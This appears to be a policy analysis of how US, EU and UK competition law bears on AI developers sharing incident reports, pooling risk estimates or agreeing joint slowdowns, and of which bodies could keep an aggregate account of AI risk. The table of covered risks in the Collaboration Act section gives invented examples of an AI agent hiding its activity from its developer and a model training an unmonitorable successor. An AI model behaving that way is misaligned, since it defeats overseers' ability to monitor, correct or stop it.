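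Suppose developer A plans to launch a better chatbot in June because it fears that B or C will launch one in July. The three exchange their plans, and A learns that neither rival will be ready before December. A can wait until November and keep charging the same price for its old chatbot. Customers would then get the better chatbot five months later, even though nobody had promised to delay. A court might also treat the exchange as evidence that the three had quietly agreed to slow down.

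### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

Safety can still matter under the ruling. If several developers write a common test that helps customers choose a safer chatbot, they can present it as a product improvement, which counts as a benefit to competition. They would have much more trouble arguing that competition itself is too dangerous in their industry, because Congress has already decided in favour of competition.

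One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate among competition experts, thinks the engineers' case may prevent courts and agencies from offsetting harm to competition with any other kind of benefit. The contributor also worries that if a court accepts safety as a reason to suppress competition, other industries will cite their own social goals to do the same.

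Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers have to consider how much it would pay if it lost. The loser of a private antitrust case normally pays three times the damage. If a court found that a joint slowdown had cost customers $1 billion, the companies would owe $3 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of them. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government decides not to.

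### Four activities, from safest to riskiest

Developers run the least risk under competition law when they share reports of past incidents. For example, a report that a supposedly offline test had a live internet connection is technical, describes a past event, and contains no pricing information. Mondaq compares this kind of sharing with the exchange of information about cybersecurity threats, which the US government has long encouraged.

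If a register linked several incidents to one testing firm, each developer could decide on its own to stop using that firm, but if they decided together, the firm could accuse them of a group boycott. An alert from a neutral registrar should therefore describe the fault and leave each developer to choose its own response.

Pooling current risk estimates is somewhat riskier legally. An estimate that a model adds between 0.1% and 0.3% a year to the risk of a chemical attack has little commercial value by itself. But if a company's estimate of the risk from using its models internally suddenly triples, rivals may guess that it is preparing a much stronger model. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but concentrated on models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have chosen this focus because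 they feared legal scrutiny.

An intermediary that publishes only totals would lower the legal risk, as would the secure sum described earlier. US antitrust agencies set a precedent in health care by offering hospitals and doctors a *safety zone* for surveys of prices and wages. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine at least five contributors, none supplying more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023. A total for six AI developers would have failed the old test if one of them accounted for 40% of the total.

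Forecasts are legally riskier still because they concern the future. A forecast of when a company will have a model with a given ability comes close to revealing its product plans, and a forecast of its release dates reveals them. Mondaq lists model capabilities, release timing and investment in training among the subjects closest to the legal limit. Developers could reduce the risk by forecasting only dangerous abilities, leaving out release dates, and letting a neutral body publish a rounded figure for the whole industry. Even so, a company that learned its rivals were slower than it had feared might feel less need to hurry, which antitrust law tries to prevent.

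The greatest legal risk comes from an agreement to limit development. If five developers agreed that each could add no more than 0.2 percentage points of risk a year, they would be promising each other to restrict what they release. A court could see this as much like a cartel's production quotas. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that agreements to slow development are open to the same objection.

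Felstead applies this to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Outside evaluators would test models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model failed would stop work on it and notify the others. The others would pause work on similar models until researchers had dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little antitrust risk if each company decides alone whether to pause, because the companies would then have no agreement. A formal contract to pause could be illegal per se.

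The companies could reduce their legal risk by each signing a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. This would not remove the risk, because one company's failed test would still cut another company's output. Notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also good evidence that the companies made an agreement.

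### Reporting to a government instead

Section 1 applies to agreements, and a company that reports to a regulator because the law requires it hasn't made an agreement with its rivals. The EU's AI Office or Cal OES could receive six confidential estimates, add them up and publish a range without any developer seeing another's figure. This is by far the simplest way to build an aggregate account under competition law. The regulator still has to be careful about what it publishes, because a table of every company's expected capabilities would give rivals the same information as a direct exchange.

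A legal duty would also solve the competition law problem with a slowdown. Felstead points out that developers would plainly not be conspiring if they stopped at certain capability thresholds because a statute required it. Informal approval from officials doesn't give the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity even if government employees had known of their programme and tacitly approved it. So the voluntary accord that the leading laboratories signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 probably wouldn't protect a slowdown that they agreed among themselves.

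Developers can, however, lobby together for a law that would slow all of them down. Since a 1961 Supreme Court case about railroads, the Sherman Act has generally not applied to joint lobbying, even when the companies would benefit from the law they want.

### American guidance since 2014

Companies once had similar doubts about sharing information on cybersecurity threats. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, acknowledged that lawyers' advice was making some firms hesitate, and issued a joint statement that antitrust shouldn't be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

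The statement covered technical details, such as the signatures of malicious software and ways to block it, but not prices, output, customers, costs or business plans. By analogy, it would support a shared register of AI incidents much better than it would support shared forecasts.

A statement of this kind only explains what the agencies intend to challenge. Mondaq notes that courts may find it persuasive, but it doesn't bind them or stop customers or states from suing. An *antitrust exemption* is stronger because it is a statute that takes certain conduct outside competition law. Congress passed one in December 2015, twenty months after the statement, as part of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under that law, companies did not violate antitrust law by exchanging information about cyber threats, or helping each other with them, for cybersecurity purposes. According to Just Security,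 the law may not have changed what was legal very much, but it made the boundary far clearer. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the exemption already covers AI safety research, but would prefer Congress to add AI expressly.

In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidance, the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), saying that it relied on outdated policy and no longer reflected the case law. The guidelines had explained how the agencies analysed joint projects and had described safety zones for projects unlikely to do harm. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now chair of the FTC, voted against withdrawing them.

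In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on new guidance. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and others urged them to address AI security. In March Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called clear and stable guidance critical, according to Eichelberger's *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says* (2026). Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April he warned AI companies not to break the rules on sharing information. The agencies don't appear to have issued new guidance by early December.

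### The limits of existing routes

A company that wants more certainty today can use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Competitors that form a joint research project notify the government within 90 days of signing a written agreement. In return, courts judge the project under the rule of reason, and if the companies lose an antitrust case, they pay only actual damages instead of triple damages. A joint laboratory that tested everyone's models for dangerous chemistry skills might qualify.

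This route suits planned research better than emergencies. An engineer who finds a flaw that may affect a rival's model wants to phone the rival that afternoon, before any written venture is in place. The Act also expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it can't protect an agreement to pause. Felstead suggests that Congress could amend it to allow restrictions tied to specific dangers, with a time limit and a review.

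Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that both often take months. That delay would be a serious problem if companies had found a dangerous ability in a model that one of them planned to release the following week, but it would matter little when setting up a register that will run for years.

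Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

### The Collaboration Act

The most developed proposal for an exemption is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. A House bill of the same name followed on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The House bill's nine sponsors include Obernolte and Trahan, the leading sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, and Lieu and Moran, who proposed the AI Kill Switch Act.

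The exemption would apply to six *covered risks*. The examples in the table are invented.

| Covered risk | Example |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or a company they control, steals, copies, builds or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | A state laboratory copies a model through thousands of false accounts |
| AI substantially helps with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A model supplies a missing step in making a nerve agent |
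| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health | A model shuts down a city's water plant |
| People lose much of their ability to monitor, contain or switch off an AI system | An agent hides its activity from its developer |
| AI improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | A model trains a successor that nobody can monitor |
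| AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries | A thief could copy a model's weights |

Companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk if they acted in good faith and for the *exclusive purpose* of studying or reducing it. Only an insubstantial part of what they did could serve another purpose. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another its testers. A company that received information would need internal controls on its use. For example, if an incident report revealed that a rival was about to release a new model, the safety team would have to keep that from the sales team.

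The bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI, if their only purpose was to reduce covered risks. The companies would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill requires no approval and sets no waiting period, so a delay could start as soon as the companies sent the notice. It also sets no maximum length for the delay.

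A company being sued would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the defence allows. Commercial motives could easily defeat that defence. For example, an email in which a manager welcomed a six-month delay because the company would earn more from its old model would be strong evidence against it.

The protection for exchanging information doesn't extend to price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotts, or exchanging prices and costs. These exclusions apply only to exchanges, and the part on delays has none of its own. That could matter for a risk budget, because dividing a total among companies somewhat resembles dividing up a market. A budget might qualify as a way of "otherwise limiting" releases. But the notice must identify a specific covered risk, so a budget for chemical weapons risks would qualify more easily than one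 for every kind of catastrophe.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies failed to prove their defence. The court could also stop an arrangement made in good faith if it was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. Suppose three American developers paused for a year while a Chinese developer caught up and released an open-weight model with fewer safeguards. To decide whether the pause had increased the overall risk, the court would need an estimate of the total risk with and without it, but the bill provides no body to make that estimate.

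The bill would also do little to create a public account of risk. The Justice Department could use the companies' notices only to decide whether to seek an injunction, and the notices would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. A safety institute that wanted to know which dangers had alarmed several developers enough to stop work would have to ask the developers. The antitrust exemption does not cover discrimination, unemployment or harm to users' mental health, so developers that pooled data on those harms would have to rely on the ordinary rules.

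### The defence bill

At one point in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Supporters hoped to avoid the slow route through Congress by using this bill, which Congress almost always passes.

The Collaboration Act had not become law by early December. The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defense policy bill on 22 July, one day before members introduced the Collaboration Act there. A motion to begin debating the Senate's version had failed on 14 July, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. On 1 December negotiators were still working on the final bill. Lau and colleagues describe a push to add limits on chip exports to China, but not one to add an antitrust exemption. If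 negotiators leave the exemption out, the Collaboration Act faces the same 3 January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

### The argument over an exemption

In his 12 September 2026 essay proposing to pace the frontier, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits on the speed of development, as Miller notes. Three days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for one. The two positions are easier to reconcile if Lehane meant the companies' existing joint safety work, since the airlines he cited as a precedent share safety reports but don't agree to limit their flights.

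Much of the public argument fails to distinguish sharing incident reports from agreeing to a joint slowdown. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". He is probably right about incident reports. On a joint slowdown, he thinks AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, similarly argues that existing law deals with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Such law covers each company's product but does little about a risk that comes from all of them together.

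Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, has been the most open to a middle course. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he said in September that the administration was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He also said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, but that nobody had asked for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, so they may have gone to other officials or approached his office later.

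Developers argue that legal uncertainty alone is enough to stop useful work, as in the Frontier Model Forum's cautious talks about model copying. According to a Just Security article, companies' lawyers can't safely authorise researchers to contact their counterparts directly, and researchers give up because legal review takes too long. The article isn't neutral, because its authors gave input on the Collaboration Act and support it through the Law Reform Institute. But the complaint is specific, and friendly speeches by officials don't resolve it, because a customer or a state could still sue.

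Just Security also makes a case for joint delays. A Chinese developer needs access to only one American model to copy its abilities, so one company gains little by restricting its model while a rival sells something similar to everyone. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, said the American lead had shrunk from 12 to 18 months to 4 to 6 months, partly because of copying. If several companies limited early access together, they might regain some of that lead. They might also want to give the government more than 30 days to test new models, which a company acting alone could see as a disadvantage.

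Ferguson objects that the largest companies would use an exemption to protect their position. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies have raised the same concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

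A safety agreement among leading developers might make it harder for new companies to compete. Suppose the three leading developers agreed that nobody should release a strong model without six months of testing by an evaluator they all recognised. A startup would be free to ignore the agreement, but large customers might start to demand the same testing, and the startup might not be able to afford six months without revenue. Just Security replies that small companies would benefit too, because they have fewer lawyers and no place in the Forum, and that the burden of proof would expose abuse. The burden of proof does expose sham agreements, but it is less useful against an agreement that really is about safety and also suits the market leaders.

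The Chamber's contributors, who answered in November, mostly rejected an exemption but wanted guidance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that Congress could write a single exemption that made sense, and wished they had more confidence in today's agencies. A third preferred guidance because agencies can change it quickly as the technology changes. At least one was willing to consider an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination without clear rules would be a slippery slope. Another wanted the government to regulate the developers in advance instead.

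Guidance from competition agencies would probably be enough for a register of incidents and for estimates pooled through a neutral body. A slowdown or risk budget agreed between companies would need more than guidance, because no agency can promise that private plaintiffs won't sue.

Amodei has moved toward supporting a legal mandate. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote on 30 November, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. His suggestions include independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. A legal mandate would remove most of the antitrust problem, but not the concern that regulation would protect large laboratories from competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture"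 because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and makers of small custom models can't.

### European and British rules

An American exemption would not protect a company in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition in the EU. It also bans *concerted practices*, in which companies coordinate without reaching an agreement. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

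If an arrangement restricts competition "by object", the European Commission doesn't have to prove that it had harmful effects. The Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, treat exchanging some future plans this way, including plans for prices, production capacity and product features that matter to consumers. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the EU's Court of Justice held that one meeting could support a finding of collusion.

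Data that are old, public or combined across many companies carry less risk, but the guidelines warn that even combined data can help companies collude in a market with very few competitors. They also recognise safeguards, such as having an independent third party receive the raw data and give participants only an aggregate. This safeguard is relevant to the industry-wide capability forecast that signatories of the EU's code of practice discussed in March 2026. The AI Office's presence at those meetings wouldn't excuse companies that told each other their release plans.

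European law, unlike American law, has an exemption in the treaty itself, which can in principle cover even a restriction by object. The companies must prove that the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress; that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit; that every restriction is indispensable; and that the agreement leaves competition in a substantial part of the market.

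Even if a shared incident register restricted competition, it could plausibly meet all four conditions. A six-month slowdown would have more difficulty meeting them. The companies could argue that safer models are a form of progress and that users share the benefit of avoiding a disaster. But they would have to show that stronger testing or safeguards without a pause wouldn't have worked. If every leading developer joined, they would also struggle to show that enough competition remained.

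The Court of Justice has sometimes allowed restrictions that serve a legitimate public aim. In 2002 it accepted that a Dutch bar association could protect the proper conduct of the legal profession by forbidding partnerships between lawyers and accountants. But in its 2023 ruling on the European Super League, a breakaway football competition, the court made clear that this reasoning doesn't cover restrictions by object. A direct agreement to hold back products would probably count as one.

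Britain's Competition Act 1998 has a similar ban and a similar four-part exemption. It also lets the secretary of state exclude an agreement from the ban for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". In 2020 the government used this power to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. It doesn't appear to have made such an order for AI. If it did, British competition law would no longer be an obstacle to a slowdown, but the companies would still have to comply with American and EU law.

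## Who could keep the account, and with what staff and powers

Competition law makes it easier for a government than for anyone else to keep an aggregate account. Several governments already collect some of the information, but none has everything the job needs.

### What the keeper needs

The keeper needs legal authority to compel data, because a company whose figures look bad has a reason to stop volunteering them. The keeper also has to impose common definitions, so that every developer estimates the same harm over the same twelve months.

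The body that keeps the account needs staff who know enough about AI to challenge a developer's estimate, and computer systems secure enough to hold details of every developer's unfixed weaknesses in one place. It must be independent of the developers and of politicians who would prefer a different total. Someone with power over the developers must also act on its findings, or the total could double without any response.

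| Candidate | Can it compel data? | Common definitions | Staff and budget | Secure systems | Independence | Route to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, and it can test models | Shared incident categories, but companies define their own risk tiers | About 140 staff, 40 on safety; no budget figure found | Legal duty of confidentiality | Part of the European Commission | Can restrict models and impose fines |
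| Cal OES | Yes, for incidents and internal use | Incident categories set by law | None found | Secure portal, restricted access | Part of the Governor's office | Annual report to legislators and the Governor |
| US center (CAISSI) | No | Can give every model the same tests | $10 million a year; no staff figure found | Can test in classified settings | No permanent head; informal reporting to the White House | Nobody has to act on its findings |
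| New Commerce office (proposed) | Yes | Could set some by regulation | None yet | None yet | The Commerce Secretary appoints its head | Emergency orders by the Secretary |
| UK AISI | No | Can give every model the same tests | Roughly $80–90 million, from press comparisons; no official figure found | Works with the national cyber agency | Part of the government | Advises other agencies |
| Industry body | No | Members can agree on them | None found | Would hold rivals' secrets | Its members run it | Members decide |
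| International body | Only if governments agree | Joint tests so far | None yet | Governments may withhold secrets | Depends on its member states | Only through governments |

The AI Office has the strongest powers today, but staffing is its weakness, because the same 40 or so safety specialists would have to enforce the law and keep the account. Cal OES has legal authority over a narrower set of reports and much less say over what happens after it receives them. It gives no staff or budget figures on its page about the programme.

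The American center has the opposite problem, with respected technical staff but no authority. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funding at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year loan, and says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the center's allocation at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The two comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

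If one specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, 30 would use up $9 million of the center's $10 million, leaving only $1 million for computing and other expenses. Developers can also pay specialists far more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the center should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", or temporary stints in government. A House bill would raise the center's budget to $20 million, but the bill's sponsor, Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that he and Trahan proposed that amount for each of three years in their June draft.

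More money wouldn't give the center influence. When the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models this year, the center seems to have tested one of them days before that model went offline, but Transformer reports that the center's evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision. In April the White House removed the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Some people think closer ties to the White House would bring the center prominence and money, but critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. An account of total risk would be an obvious target for such changes.

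The UK institute can't compel anything either, but it has more influence over its own government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for recent models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American center. A British total of AI risk would still rely on foreign companies choosing to cooperate.

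A new office in the US Commerce Department could combine legal authority with access to most of the leading developers. Rep. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would create one, the Office of AI Security, Broadband Breakfast reports. But Trahan's office says the bill would give the Under Secretary only narrow power to make regulations. A company might argue that this power doesn't cover demanding a probability of catastrophe in a standard format, so Congress would do better to write that demand into the law.

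An industry body could run an incident register, but it couldn't credibly report that its own members' combined risk was too high. Only an international body could cover every country's developers, though the existing network of safety institutes has no power over companies.

### The precedent from finance

The United States had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Different agencies supervised banks, brokers and insurers, and no agency was responsible for the risk of the whole system. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that the Treasury Secretary chairs. It also created the Office of Financial Research, part of the Treasury, which supplies the council with data and analysis.

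The research office can demand data from financial companies, by subpoena if necessary, although it must first check whether another regulator already has the data. Fees on large financial companies fund the office, which has usually spent several times what the AI center receives. The office also helped introduce a 20-character code that identifies the same firm in every dataset, much like the codes in an anonymous incident register.

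Some of the US Office of Financial Research's most useful data concern repos, which are short-term loans secured by assets such as government bonds. In a 2022 pilot, nine dealers reported to the office on loans made directly between two parties, a part of the market that regulators had little data on. In more than 70% of the lending against US government bonds, the lender had advanced the full value of the bonds, with no safety margin. No dealer could have learned how common these terms were from its own loans alone. The office made the reporting permanent in 2024, 14 years after the Dodd-Frank Act created it.

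The council's members look at indicators, including an index of market stress that the research office builds from 33 variables, and describe the main dangers in an annual report. They don't calculate the chance of a financial crisis. The closest thing to a total comes from the Federal Reserve, which tests the largest banks against a hypothetical recession. In 2024 it projected losses of nearly $685 billion across 31 banks. The Fed can add these losses because every bank faces the same scenario and the Fed applies its own models. The sum still leaves out much of the damage that failing banks do to each other, just as a sum of developers' risks leaves out the risk from attackers who combine AI models.

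The council has had more trouble turning findings into action. It can put a company that isn't a bank under the Fed's supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, and it has done this to four companies. One of them, the insurer MetLife, sued, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned the decision, partly because the council hadn't assessed how likely MetLife was to get into financial distress. By 2018 the council had released the other three. An AI regulator might lose a similar case if it restricted a developer because of what the developer's models could do, without estimating how likely they were to cause harm.

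Asset managers complained that a 2013 study by the research office misunderstood their business. Other critics think the system is too weak. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the council could do little more than make recommendations about risks spread across many firms. The collapse of the investment firm Archegos in 2021 showed that large gaps remained. Several banks had financed its bets without seeing how much it had borrowed from the others, and they lost more than $10 billion between them. Funding from fees hasn't fully protected the research office from politics, since the first Trump administration cut its staff and budget.

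### Outside verifiers, evaluators and auditors

A small keeper could rely on outside assessors to check each developer's figures. The *independent verification organisations* in the FRONTIER Act would have the widest access, with the right to see a very large developer's unredacted records at any time. If they determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

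Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law, and that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails. But competition could make the total risk harder to calculate. If two verifiers use different methods, their estimates may differ as much as those for the twin nuclear plants at Wolf Creek and Callaway, and nobody would know how much of the gap reflected a real difference in risk. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by giving every verifier the same scenarios to assess, as the Fed does with banks.

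The summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no limit on how many developers one verifier may serve, so a verifier could examine several. It wouldn't have to combine its findings across them, and only the Under Secretary would receive every verifier's findings. Each developer would also choose its own verifier, which could create a conflict of interest like that of the credit rating agencies before 2008, which gave high ratings to many bad securities while the banks that issued them paid the fees. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

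The evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies would see more daily practice and less finished work. According to Holland & Knight, he compared them to bank supervisors, who work inside large banks with broad access to data and staff. But bank supervisors work for a regulator that can compare banks, and a bank can't remove them. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. If Anthropic and OpenAI both chose METR, it would have access to two rivals, but it could combine their figures only if both contracts allowed it.

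The White House accord of 29 September 2026 promises auditors too. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It sets out four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

- technical controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
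- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord names no common auditor or test method, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Two companies could hire the same auditor, but each report would go to a separate board, and none would have to go to the government. By November the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor whether the companies keep their promises. The audits would be more useful for an aggregate account if the signatories sent them all to one office in the same format.

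### Scattered records

Suppose a developer trains a model in California, sells it in Europe and lets the British and American government institutes test it. The AI Office has the safety report, Cal OES has a summary of the risk from internal use, UK AISI has one set of test results and the American center has another, perhaps classified. An analyst would need all four to estimate the model's risk, and then the same records for every other developer.

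The number of recipients is growing, and New York's oversight office will join them in January. Lau and colleagues report that a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in Congress plans to respond rapidly to incidents and assess their causes, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community. A federal law could bring the American records together. But if it also overrode the states' laws, and a later Congress or president weakened the federal office, nobody would be left to collect them. Trahan's revision would lower that risk by keeping stronger state laws in force.

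Safety institutes could also lose access at any time, because a developer unhappy with a published result can refuse to share its next model. A government can withdraw cooperation too. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department took down a web page about its testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

### China and the incident channel

No candidate regularly receives confidential risk data from Chinese developers. In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay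 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

An exchange of methods could help later comparisons, but it wouldn't supply test results or risk estimates. Neither government appears to have planned to share those. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary of the dialogue didn't mention testing. The article also found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would count as a reportable incident.

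Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in mid-November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Even that agreement isn't in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

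Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own large AI developers disclose serious incidents at home. The two sides would also need to settle how grave an incident must be before one alerts the other, and would probably have to put technical experts on the job. The governments couldn't alert each other to an incident until a company had reported it, so an alert to Beijing could have taken as long as the 84 days that Australia waited to hear from OpenAI.

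If the channel works, the two governments could also use it to share one figure, the number of incidents above the agreed threshold that each country's developers reported in the last quarter. That would reveal no company's secrets. The figure would not be a probability, so a keeper of the account with estimates only from Western developers could present the lower end of its range as a minimum for the world, but not the upper end as a maximum.
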